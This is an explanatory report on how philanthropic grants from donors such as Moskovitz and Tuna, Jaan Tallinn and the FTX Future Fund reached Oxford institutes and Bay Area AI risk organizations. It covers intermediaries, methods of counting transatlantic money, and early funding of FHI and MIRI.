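# Philanthropic money between Oxford institutes and Bay Area AI risk organizations

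## Which institutes and donors are involved, and how does a grant reach them?

Research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, from misuse to the loss of human control, depends heavily on charitable money. Much of this research is done at institutes in Oxford, England, and at nonprofits and university centres around San Francisco and Berkeley, California. Since about 2015, a few donors have funded work in both places. The main donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a married couple who give on the advice of the San Francisco grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn. The FTX Future Fund, whose money came from a cryptocurrency exchange, was another for nine months in 2022.

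That overlap raises the questions of how much money crossed the Atlantic, in which direction, and whether whoever paid could also make decisions. Answering them requires knowing who the parties are and whose name is on a grant, which is often not the name one would expect.

### The Oxford institutes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005. The research group was initially set up for three years but lasted until April 2024. According to FHI, its staff came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. They worked on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-run potential), AI safety and AI governance, but also on pandemics, human enhancement and the search for extraterrestrial life. A grant to FHI therefore did not necessarily fund work on AI.

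The same caution applies even more to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which was also part of the university and ran from 2018 to July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied questions that matter to people who want to do the most good from an impartial standpoint. Some of their papers concern AI, such as how to design an artificial agent that does not resist being switched off, but many more concern population ethics, decision theory and the discounting of the future.

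The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the only one of the three devoted wholly to AI. It studies how governments and companies should manage the technology. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it inside FHI in 2018, and GovAI traces its origins to two slightly older groups, one at Oxford and one at Yale. It left the university in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit. It stayed in Oxford for some years, and its *Annual Report 2025* mentions a new London office.

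### The Bay Area organizations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is older than FHI; Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For most of its history, its staff did theoretical research on how to make a very capable AI system safe, but since 2023 they have prioritized policy and warning the public. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the discussion forum LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley. For years it was a project of CFAR rather than a separate charity.

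Three of the others do technical work. Redwood Research, founded in 2021, develops methods for using AI systems safely even when nobody can be sure they are trustworthy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano started the same year, does theoretical research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. ARC's evaluations team, which measured what the newest models could do, became a separate organization, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, combines research with training and public advocacy.

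These are all independent charities, but the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is part of the University of California, Berkeley, much as FHI was part of Oxford. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it in 2016. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a charity that mainly helps such university groups. It hires assistants, buys equipment and pays bills for them when the university would do so slowly or not at all.

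Effective Ventures (EV) and OpenAI fit neither list. EV is a linked pair of charities, one British and one American, formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism. It housed many projects of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and it sometimes received grants meant for other organizations. OpenAI, in San Francisco, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and now builds and sells AI models, so it is hard to group with a research charity of twenty staff.

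### The donors and those who advise them

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. He and Tuna set up a foundation, Good Ventures, but gave it no grantmaking staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, that they instead worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to create a separate project that other donors could also use. The project, Open Philanthropy, became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, saying it wanted to serve more donors (Coefficient Giving 2025). Its dedicated work with donors other than Good Ventures had begun in earnest only in 2024. Most of the grants to Oxford and the Bay Area were therefore made under the name Open Philanthropy, very largely with Moskovitz and Tuna's money.

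The couple and their adviser are legally separate, but less separate in practice. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the staff who investigate grants work for Coefficient Giving LLC, a company that does not itself make grants. Tuna chairs the company's board of managers, and Moskovitz sits on it. The couple therefore help oversee the company that recommends grants of their money, and also receive its recommendations.

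Tallinn made his first fortune as one of the engineers behind Skype, the internet telephone service, and was an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. He is Estonian, so his money originates in neither Oxford nor the Bay Area, although much of it has passed through American organizations. He gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, a changing group of independent assessors evaluates them, and donors then pay the grants. The donors' stated priorities guide the assessors but don't bind them. Tallinn is the main donor, and in several rounds, including both of those in 2022, he is the only one on SFF's grant list. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb also gave through SFF in 2020 and 2021, and the 2026 round includes money from Moskovitz, who usually gives separately from Tallinn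 through another grantmaker.

The FTX Future Fund was part of the charitable foundation of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran from the Bahamas. The fund opened in February 2022 and ended that November, when the exchange collapsed.

### Five roles in one grant

One SFF grant shows how many parties can be involved between a donor and a researcher. In the first half of 2021, SFF recommended $478,000 from Tallinn for the "BERI-FHI Collaboration". Tallinn was the donor, SFF the grantmaker that recommended the grant, BERI the legal recipient, and FHI the beneficiary. BERI, a charity in Berkeley, California, acted as an intermediary by taking the money and providing people and services to FHI, in Oxford. Someone who reads only the payee's name or only the grant's purpose will therefore see only one of the two organizations.

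A grant may also pass through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity called the sponsor. Once the donor pays money in, it belongs to the sponsor, and the donor can claim the tax deduction immediately. The donor, or an adviser the donor appoints, can recommend grants from the account but cannot legally require them. SFF keeps such a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Open Philanthropy has used accounts there and at the National Philanthropic Trust, as well as Good Ventures itself.

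Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* suggests that a sponsor exercises very little independence. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation makes grants in this area only when Coefficient Giving recommends them, and Coefficient Giving tells recipients to spend minimal time on the reports the foundation asks for. It is reasonable to treat Coefficient Giving's recommendation as the real decision and the foundation's approval as a legal check.

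An American charity that wants to remain a public charity may have to show the tax authorities that its support is broad enough. Grants from the two donor-advised funds count as public support, but grants from Good Ventures do not, even when the same couple supplied the money. A charity funded mostly by one couple can therefore look more broadly supported on its tax return than it is.

### From first conversation to bank account

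Ordinary Open Philanthropy grants often involve no application. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a staff investigator usually picks out a promising organization, such as a Berkeley charity that wants to hire two researchers, and asks for a conversation. If the conversation goes well, the investigator writes a short note for senior colleagues, who can end the process before the charity has spent much time on it. The document describes recent practice and may not match every grant of the 2010s.

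An investigation follows, which typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the charity's time. The investigator asks what the researchers would do, what might go wrong, and how the charity would use a larger or smaller sum. A large multi-year commitment usually takes four to six months. The investigator then sends a longer paper arguing for the grant to a manager and the senior leadership, who mostly decide within two weeks. Renewals can skip the first step, and certain senior staff can recommend grants from a small pool without the standard approval.

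At that point the decision is effectively made, though nobody is legally committed to pay yet. Coefficient Giving sends its recommendation to the funder, which may be Good Ventures, a donor-advised fund, or Coefficient Giving's own public charity. The funder then does legal checks. More than 99.5 percent of the grants that reach this stage have been paid, and in most of the exceptions the recipient asked to cancel or postpone.

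For the Berkeley charity the checks amount to little more than a search of the tax authorities' database. An institution abroad has more to do. The payer must generally either establish that the foreign body is the equivalent of an American public charity or take on a duty to follow how it spends the money, and it also checks the names of key staff against sanctions lists. The difference shows in the waiting times for 2024:

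| Recipient | Median days to payment |
|---|---|
| American nonprofit | 22 |
| American university | 50 |
| Nonprofit outside the United States | 40 |
| University outside the United States | 76 |

Coefficient Giving starts this count at conditional approval in one place and at formal approval in another, so the differences between the rows are more reliable than the absolute numbers. US and foreign universities are both slow, and foreign ones are the slowest.

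The last step is payment, which Coefficient Giving will make only to an account in the legal recipient's name. Our charity would receive the grant in its own account. A grant for GPI would have gone to the University of Oxford, because GPI was not a legal body and could not have its own account. The university may also keep money for buildings and administration, which Coefficient Giving limits to 10 percent of a project's direct costs. For a project with $1 million in direct research costs, that would be at most an additional $100,000. The usual limit for other recipients is 15 percent.

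If a grant is for a specified project, the recipient must return any money it has not spent or contracted to spend by the closing date, unless it obtains an extension. General support, which the recipient may use for any of its work, has no such requirement. An investigator usually asks for an update about every six months, and formal written reports are uncommon.

### Who may hire and spend

An institute inside a university cannot employ anyone. The university signs the contracts and holds the money, and the institute's director needs its consent to advertise a post. At Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) needed the consent of the Faculty of Philosophy. By FHI's account, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020. Open Philanthropy had recommended a three-year grant to FHI in 2018, a large part of it conditional on successful hiring, but this did not prevent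 the freeze. A donor can tie a gift to a purpose or decline to give again, but it cannot appoint a researcher over the university's objection.

Paying through an intermediary makes this arrangement slightly more flexible. In the second half of 2020, the SFF money for FHI's programme for young researchers went to the University of Oxford. In the next round, the money for FHI went to BERI, which could hire people itself. The switch may have been a way around the freeze, but the timing alone is weak evidence because BERI had similar arrangements with CHAI and a Cambridge centre.

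An independent charity's board has final say over how it is run. California law gives a nonprofit corporation's powers to its board of directors, and English law gives a charity's trustees general control of its administration. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the budget and is accountable for whether the money served the charity's purposes. Donors have a vote only if they sit on the board.

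GovAI has operated both within the university and outside it. When Dafoe was offered a chance at a senior post at the AI company DeepMind in 2021, the university ruled that he could not hold both positions, and GovAI announced that it would become an independent nonprofit with its own board. At its relaunch, GovAI said the new structure gave it more flexibility and that it planned to do more to bring people into the field. The legal recipient of its SFF grants changed from BERI to the Centre for Effective Altruism (called Effective Ventures Foundation by 2023) and then, by 2025, to GovAI's own corporation. The recipient of Lightcone's SFF grants also changed, though Lightcone stayed in Berkeley. Until 2024 the grants went to CFAR, whose board had the final legal say over how Lightcone spent them.

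## How should money that crosses the Atlantic be counted?

The parties to a grant may be in three different places, so whether the money crossed the Atlantic depends on which of them one compares. At least three rules are reasonable:

- The donor rule starts at the donor's home and ends where the final recipient works.
- The grantmaker rule starts at the seat of the organization that picks the grant, and also ends with the final recipient.
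- The payee rule starts at the donor's home and ends with whoever legally receives the grant.

The rules give the same result for many grants. If Good Ventures pays Redwood Research, everyone is in the Bay Area and no money crosses the Atlantic. The results differ for Tallinn's $478,000 for BERI's work with FHI. By the donor rule, the money stayed in Europe, because his home is in Estonia. SFF is a virtual fund with no obvious seat, but if its account in Silicon Valley counts as one, the money went east. By the payee rule, it went west, from Estonia to Berkeley.

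### GovAI's grant by way of Berkeley

In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000 for GovAI, which was then still part of FHI. GovAI planned to use it for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. The grant went "via the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative" (BERI), so BERI was the legal recipient. The donors' foundation and the grantmaker were both in San Francisco. Under the donor and grantmaker rules, the $450,000 therefore counts as money sent from California to Oxford, but under the payee rule it counts as a transfer within the Bay Area.

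Open Philanthropy lists this grant under GovAI, so a reader of the list would not know that BERI was involved. It also made a $35,000 grant to BERI for research at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, another group at the university, but listed that one under BERI. The "organization" column therefore sometimes holds the beneficiary and sometimes the payee. Anyone who totals the grants by that column is applying the donor rule to some grants and the payee rule to others.

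The list under GovAI can also mislead because it runs to 2025, long after GovAI left the university. Its ten entries total about $13.0 million, and only the $450,000 grant has a title that places it before the move.

BERI's role extended beyond GovAI and Open Philanthropy. It was also the receiving charity for the Oxford China Policy Lab in every Survival and Flourishing Fund round from 2022 to 2026 that included the lab. The practice has continued since FHI closed, and counting grants by payee would still miss Oxford money today.

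### MIRI's missing $1.46 million

Open Philanthropy gives the size of MIRI's 2020 grant as $7,703,750. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* describes what is evidently the same grant in nearly the same words, but gives the amount as $6,243,750, which is $1,460,000 less.

When MIRI announced the grant, it attributed $1.46 million to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky, 2019) had announced that Delo would initially provide around $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to allocate. Its examples of relevant grants included both CHAI and FHI, so Delo might have become another donor to both sides of the Atlantic. Delo is a British citizen who studied at Oxford, so the $1.46 million could easily be recorded as British money going to California.

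That would be wrong for two reasons. The less important one is that Delo seems to have lived in Hong Kong. The Wall Street Journal's *BitMEX Co-Founder Sentenced to Probation on U.S. Compliance Charge* (2022) described Hong Kong as his home before prosecutors charged him, though the U.S. Department of Justice called him "of the United Kingdom and Hong Kong", which leaves some doubt. If "home" means a donor's residence rather than his nationality, his gift would probably have crossed the Pacific.

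The larger reason is that Delo never paid. American prosecutors indicted him in September 2020, according to OffshoreAlert's *Benjamin Delo*, and he later pleaded guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, an anti-money-laundering law. Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership. In an update to the announcement, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had never received money from him and that Moskovitz and Tuna had fully funded the affected grants. MIRI added a note that other funders had covered Delo's part and that its grant had stayed the same size. All $7.7 million therefore went from donors with a San Francisco foundation to a charity in Berkeley.

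Good Ventures' entry still lists the smaller sum, perhaps because nobody updated it or because the couple paid the rest through another vehicle, such as a donor-advised fund. Neither Open Philanthropy's update nor MIRI's is enough to determine which. The answer doesn't change a count by donor, but it matters to anyone who treats Good Ventures' database as a full account of the couple's giving. Open Philanthropy had told "a few grantees" that Delo was paying part of their grants, so other announcements from that period may contain the same mistake.

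### GPI's payees

Open Philanthropy's money reached GPI by several routes. *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* names Americans for Oxford, an American charity that collects gifts for the university, as the channel for the 2018 grant. In 2020 Open Philanthropy sent money through the university itself, and by February 2023 it was using Effective Ventures Foundation.

| Award date | Pounds | Dollars | Dollars per pound | Paid through |
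|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | £2,410,953 | $3,112,969 | 1.291 | Americans for Oxford |
| April 2020 | not given | $3,298,715 | – | University of Oxford |
| June 2021 | £2,391,333 | $3,333,997 | 1.394 | University of Oxford |
| August 2022 | £2,005,206 | $2,296,001 | 1.145 | not given |
| February 2023 | £2,065,000 | $2,506,291 | 1.214 | Effective Ventures Foundation |
| October 2023 | £2,395,000 | $3,078,461 | 1.285 | Effective Ventures Foundation and the university |

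These awards total $17.6 million. Under the donor and grantmaker rules, all of it went from San Francisco to Oxford. Under the payee rule, the 2018 grant stayed in the United States, which reduces the amount that crossed the Atlantic by about 18 percent. The 2023 grants also crossed under the payee rule if "Effective Ventures Foundation" means the British charity. It probably does, since the American one usually appears with "USA" in its name.

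Even when the payee is on the right side of the Atlantic, it can be a different organization from the one the money was for. A total for Effective Ventures would include some of GPI's operating costs, which a total for the University of Oxford would leave out. Readers can't correct this from the last entry in the table, because Open Philanthropy combined two grants made through two channels and gave only their sum. FHI also sometimes received money through Effective Ventures. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support*, an unofficial copy of Open Philanthropy's text, lists $400,000 sent this way in November 2021.

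### Pounds, dates and double counting

Whichever rule is chosen, the amounts will still contain errors, most visibly from exchange rates. The award in Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2021)* is 19 percent larger in pounds than the one in Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2022)*, but 45 percent larger in dollars. At the 2021 rate, the 2022 award would have been about $2.80 million instead of $2.30 million. Pounds are probably the better guide to what an Oxford institute could afford, but the 2020 entry has no figure in pounds.

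The dollar figure for 2018 is also inexact. Open Philanthropy estimated it because it planned to pay in annual instalments and could not know the later exchange rates. In August 2019 it added more money and raised the amount on the original entry, so the $3.1 million listed under February 2018 includes an unspecified amount committed eighteen months later.

Multi-year grants make annual totals particularly unreliable. GPI has no award with a 2019 date, although it had a five-year grant running and got the supplement that year. In late 2022 it had at least three awards running at once. A chart of awards by year would show GPI's funding fluctuating, though its income may have been fairly steady.

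Good Ventures' *How do we decide what to fund?* explains that Good Ventures publishes each grant under the date it committed the money, but that the $575 million it reports for Open Philanthropy's recommendations in 2023 consists of payments made that year. That total includes instalments on older grants and leaves out later instalments on new ones, so adding up the entries for 2023 will not produce $575 million. Similarly, MIRI was due to receive about $1.06 million in 2020 from its 2019 grant, as well as the first money from its new two-year grant.

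A recipient may spend less than it receives, as FHI did with its 2018 grant. Because FTX collapsed, an award from the FTX Future Fund is weak evidence that the money was paid.

Regranted money can also be counted twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from Tallinn. Counting both his gifts to BERI and the grants SFF made with that money includes the same $2 million twice. BERI also gave MIRI $300,000 in 2020. Both are Bay Area organizations, so adding what each received overstates what the area as a whole received. Leaving out the first transfer whenever the second is already counted avoids this. The same method works for the Long-Term Future Fund, which regrants donations, including Tallinn's.

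Adding Open Philanthropy's database to Good Ventures' produces a cruder version of the same error, since the grants generally appear in both.

### What the donors publish

Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* says the organization published "almost all" of its grants. The exceptions included grantees in countries whose governments target charity workers, grantees working on contentious political issues whose opponents might use the information, and grantees who asked for privacy. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* now says the "vast majority". Neither page gives the number or total value of the unpublished grants.

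The missing grants probably do not include a large one to FHI or MIRI, because both are well known and often announced their own funding. The gap may be larger for AI policy, which is contentious enough to fall under the second exception.

Grants to individuals are a known gap in the records. Since 2023 Open Philanthropy has left most individuals' names off new entries and removed some from old ones, so it may be impossible to tell that a scholarship went to a researcher in Oxford. Some entries also group several grants together, and new entries can take a few months to appear.

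The most useful details were in the short summaries that Coefficient Giving produced for most grants from 2012 until mid-2025. These details include the word "via", the amount in pounds and the length of the grant. Coefficient Giving's spreadsheet lacks all three. DataHub's copy, *Open Philanthropy Grants*, has columns only for the grant, organization, focus area, amount and date. Good Ventures' spreadsheet, in DataHub's *Good Ventures Grants*, has no payee column either. Without these summaries, it will often be harder to tell an intermediary from a final recipient for grants made after mid-2025.

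Good Ventures' American tax returns offer a partial check. Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page from a grant-data vendor, counts 493 grants worth $357.5 million in the 2024 return. But the return covers only the foundation's own payments, so it will miss grants that the couple funded through donor-advised funds.

The table from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is better suited to this kind of count because it lists the donor, the organization and the receiving charity in separate columns. SFF's total should not be counted as Tallinn's, because it includes money from other donors. In the second half of 2023, for example, SFF's grant for the Oxford China Policy Lab consisted of $252,000 from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, and only $1,000 from Tallinn.

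The amounts in the table are recommendations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) warns that some grants might not happen and that others might be added later. SFF also makes payments, called Speculation Grants, before the assessors finish. A lab at the Australian National University had already received $480,000 when the assessors recommended $32,000, and SFF's main table lists the larger amount. For the whole round, SFF recommended $19.01 million and expected to distribute $19.86 million.

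Since 2025, many entries have listed two amounts for Tallinn alone. GovAI's, for instance, lists $60,000 plus $696,000. The second amount is probably a matching pledge, which would depend on what the applicant raised elsewhere. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* links to such a scheme and describes it as an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)* lists the two amounts as a single grant of $756,000, which may be more than GovAI received. It also dates grants to "January" or "July" when SFF gives only a half-year.

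SFF's table does not cover everything Tallinn gives. Tallinn puts his 2024 donations at $51 million in "endpoint grants", plus $2.0 million for administration and software. SFF's table lists roughly $39 million from him for that year, including entries from a separate committee and a round on computer hardware. Some of the gap may come from timing, but he probably gave several million dollars through other routes.

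The database of EA Funds, the organization behind the Long-Term Future Fund, is a source for regranted money. It lists the fund, project, grantee and amount, but only for what EA Funds calls its "public grants".

### The rule for the totals

The totals below follow the donor rule, mainly because they are meant to show who paid for whose research, and BERI's address is little guide to that when the researchers are in Oxford. They count awards, in the dollar amounts that the donors or their grantmakers publish. Payments would be a better measure, but nobody publishes them grant by grant for all of these donors. Converting everything again at one exchange rate would only make the figures look more exact, because most of the instalment dates are unknown.

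The $450,000 awarded to GovAI counts as money from California to Oxford, as does each award to GPI. The $7,703,750 awarded to MIRI counts in full as money from Moskovitz and Tuna that stayed in the Bay Area. BERI's total includes support for BERI itself but excludes money it received for a named institute.

Counting money from where the donor is based gives odd results for Tallinn's gifts. His money for Oxford does not cross the Atlantic, while his money for Berkeley crosses it westward, even if both came from the same account in Silicon Valley. The FTX Future Fund's grants to Oxford do cross, from the Bahamas. Readers who care more about where the decisions were made may prefer to count from where the grantmaker is based, which would treat many of Tallinn's grants to Oxford as American.

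Identifying the final recipient sometimes takes judgement as well. If BERI hires an assistant in California to work for an Oxford institute, the institute benefits but the salary is paid in California. Given this ambiguity and the exchange-rate problem, a 10 percent difference between two totals means very little, but it is much harder to explain why one total would be several times the other.

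## Who paid for each side before 2017?

Most of the recipients counted here did not exist before 2017. Of the three Oxford institutes, only FHI was running. The Bay Area had MIRI and CFAR, joined in 2016 by Russell's CHAI. Oxford also had the Centre for Effective Altruism, later Effective Ventures, but it has its own line in the totals. The early history is therefore mainly about two small budgets, FHI's and MIRI's, and whether any donor funded both.

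### FHI and the James Martin gift

FHI began with money from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur turned futurist and philanthropist. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to the journalist Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Bostrom had heard from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher, that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and he made his case to the university's development office. The institute's folklore also includes a lucky seat next to Martin at a donors' dinner, but the details are unclear twenty years later.

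The money reached FHI through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift set up inside the university. The first grant could pay a few people for three years. Most of what is public about FHI's later income comes from one of Bostrom's first hires. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives these sums:

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
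| Oxford Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| One private donor, as a supplement to that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| A small number of private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |

Sandberg estimates that 60 percent came from the School, 20 percent from Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. The total is about £4.2 million or £4.4 million, depending on whether the £760,000 already includes the £225,000. His percentages fit either total. The first £1.3 million was less than 2 percent of what Martin gave Oxford.

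Funding from Amlin, an insurance company, is the clearest case of money steering FHI's research in its first decade, but it had little to do with AI. Reinsurers insure other insurers, and many of them rely on the same few models of hurricanes and other catastrophes. Amlin wanted to know whether an error in a shared model could hurt all of them at once. FHI worked on this until 2015 and produced a scoring system for the risk, but Sandberg concedes that the project "was not a natural fit". He also quotes a complaint from within FHI that a shortage of private donors forced the institute to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work.

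The 60/20/20 split also leaves out several grants. The European Union paid for a project on human enhancement from 2006 to 2008, but Sandberg gives no amount. The European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research, awarded €2 million for work on how to make decisions under radical uncertainty. The Future of Life Institute gave FHI researchers $1.8 million in 2015. At that year's exchange rates, the last two awards were together worth roughly £2.5 million, more than half of the table's total. Adding them would reduce the Oxford Martin School's share from 60 percent to a little under 40. Sandberg may have omitted them because much of the money arrived after 2016, but his percentages describe FHI's older donors better than its funding by the end of the period.

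FHI was also a partner in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which started in 2016. Sandberg gives no figure for FHI's share of the Centre's funding, and there is no good basis for estimating it.

### MIRI's individual donors

MIRI depended on gifts from individuals, many of whom had made money in technology. It had no university backing and no equivalent of the Martin School. Its most important early donor was Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal. He began donating between 2004 and 2009, under the executive director who moved the organization to the Bay Area, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

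*SIAI* (2011) analyzes the early tax returns of MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It lists three large gifts in 2007: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. The prospective donor who wrote it had expected to find many small contributors and was surprised by how much the organization relied on a few big ones.

MIRI still depended heavily on Thiel a few years later, though less than FHI depended on the Martin School. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), MIRI staff said they had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which would make his share 36 to 50 percent. The 2010 tax return lists $756,002 in contributions, which would put his share at about a third, though the two periods may not match exactly.

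MIRI also earned money from the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Thiel had helped to found. Programme income, which had come entirely from the Summit in earlier years, made up 30 percent of revenue in 2011. It almost disappeared after MIRI sold the conference, so MIRI relied even more on gifts.

Contributions to MIRI grew from about $1.0 million in 2012 to $1.6 million in 2015 and $2.3 million in 2016, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. They totaled $8.9 million from 2010 to 2016. Open Philanthropy began making direct grants to organizations in this field in 2016. MIRI's donor base had also broadened by then. Its executive director, Soares (2015), reported that the summer 2015 fundraising drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors. That was about 40 percent of the year's contributions.

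The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) publishes its larger donors by name, which FHI did not do in any comparable way. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation, $773,137 from Jed McCaleb, $750,000 from the programmer Loren Merritt, $639,196 from Edwin Evans and $146,700 from Cartmell. These are lifetime totals up to April 2026, some of which include matching funds, so they can't show who paid what before 2017. The largest total, Open Philanthropy's $15.9 million, is especially misleading about the early years.

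Evans appears to be the Edwin Evans who chaired MIRI's board from at least 2014. If so, one of MIRI's larger donors also had a vote on its budget and its choice of director. FHI's donors could not hold a similar seat because the institute was part of the university.

### Did anyone give to both?

Tallinn is the best candidate. In 2012 the Lifeboat Foundation, an existential-risk nonprofit, described him as one of the ten largest donors since 2010 to the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His direct gifts to MIRI now total $1,631,447, but an older copy of MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1,085,447. That copy already includes donors who first gave well after 2016, so his direct gifts before 2017 were at most $1,085,447 and could have been much smaller.

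His gifts to FHI are harder to date. Fortune (2020) called him a prominent donor to FHI and said he had also given to MIRI, but did not include years or amounts. If he was already giving to FHI before 2016, he is one of the individuals Sandberg left unnamed, who gave less than £1 million in total.

The names of FHI's private donors appear in only a few places. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Thanks* (2014), a brief notice, acknowledges a contribution from a company called Investling Group but does not give the amount. FHI also ran an Alexander Tamas Initiative on AI safety, presumably named after its funder. There is no good evidence that Thiel gave to FHI in these years, although he could have done so anonymously.

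The uncertainty affects only about a fifth of the income in Sandberg's split. About 80 percent came from the Martin School and Amlin, and neither is on MIRI's donor list. Shared donors would account for that whole fifth only if every private individual who supported FHI also supported MIRI, which is very unlikely.

### Musk's $10 million

The first large sum that clearly went to both sides came through a third organization, the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI is a Boston-based charity that works on risks from powerful technologies, and Tallinn co-founded it in 2014. In January 2015 FLI brought 79 people to Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI, and Tallinn alone paid for the conference. Afterwards Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, promised FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial.

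The Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to award about $6 million of this in a first open competition and keep the other $4 million for later. Nearly 300 researchers and groups applied. FLI's *Making a Difference* (2015) reports that they requested a total of $105 million.

FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. This made it practically impossible to spend the full $6 million if any of the winners had short projects. For example, if FLI committed all $2 million in the first year but $500,000 of it went to one-year projects, $500,000 would go unused in each of the next two years. FLI could not move that money forward to start more projects immediately.

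Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which got around this problem and raised the total. It suggested that some applicants spread their projects over more years so that Musk's money could cover them, and many agreed. This was an early grant in the field for Open Philanthropy, which had named AI risk a priority only that March. The money went to FLI, so it does not appear under FHI or MIRI.

### What the reviewers decided

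FLI used 16 reviewers and two rounds. Finalists from the first round submitted second proposals, and a review panel met in late June to compare them and decide the awards. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, about one in eight applicants. The awards totaled about 7 percent of the money applicants had requested.

Open Philanthropy helped review the proposals as well as fund them. Howie Lempel, its programme officer, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now head of the AI company Anthropic. Around May they concluded that $6 million would leave promising work unfunded, and Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its staff also attended the June meeting, where they concentrated on the proposals whose funding depended on the size of its grant. They settled on $1,186,000 because that would cover every proposal the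 panel had put in its strongest group.

By Open Philanthropy's account, the panel judged the proposals and Open Philanthropy decided how far down the ranking funding would go. This gave it real influence over projects near the cutoff, but much less over those that Musk's $6 million would have covered anyway.

Open Philanthropy thought that the panel chose well and favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing AI safety community. It had helped to fund the competition, so it was not a disinterested judge, but it did publish criticisms. FLI's early estimate of the number of very strong proposals had been too high, and Open Philanthropy saw a conflict between FLI's roles as a partner and as a grant seeker. Some strong proposals from leading institutions also dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly due to tight budgets, because FLI had told finalists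 that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance. Four of the 32 research awards fell between $98,000 and $100,000, which is consistent with pressure to keep requests low.

The largest of the 32 research awards may also have involved a conflict of interest. It went to Stuart Russell, whom FLI's annual report calls "FLI's Stuart Russell". The report doesn't name the reviewers, so it doesn't show whether he had any part in the process. An independent panel might well have chosen him too, since he was among the best-known computer scientists to take AI risk seriously.

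### Where the awards went

The 37 winners comprised 32 research projects, one centre and four conferences or courses. The awards relevant to Oxford and the Bay Area organizations were:

| Recipient | Lead applicant and subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford (FHI), with Cambridge | Nick Bostrom, centre for AI strategy and policy | $1,500,000 |
| University of Oxford (FHI) | Owain Evans, how AI could learn human values | $227,212 |
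| Centre for Effective Altruism, Oxford | Owen Cotton-Barratt, uncertainty in AI safety | $119,670 |
| University of Oxford (outside FHI) | Michael Wooldridge, code of ethics for AI research | $125,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | Stuart Russell, aligning AI with human values | $342,727 |
| University of California, Berkeley | Paul Christiano, human oversight of AI | $50,000 |
| MIRI | Benja Fallenstein, aligning superintelligent AI | $250,000 |
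| MIRI | Katja Grace, the AI Impacts forecasting project | $49,310 |
| CFAR | Anna Salamon, rationality training for AI researchers | $111,757 |

FHI's two awards total $1.73 million. Sandberg's total of $1.8 million evidently includes Cotton-Barratt's award. Cotton-Barratt also worked at FHI but applied through the Centre for Effective Altruism, so his award belongs on that charity's line.

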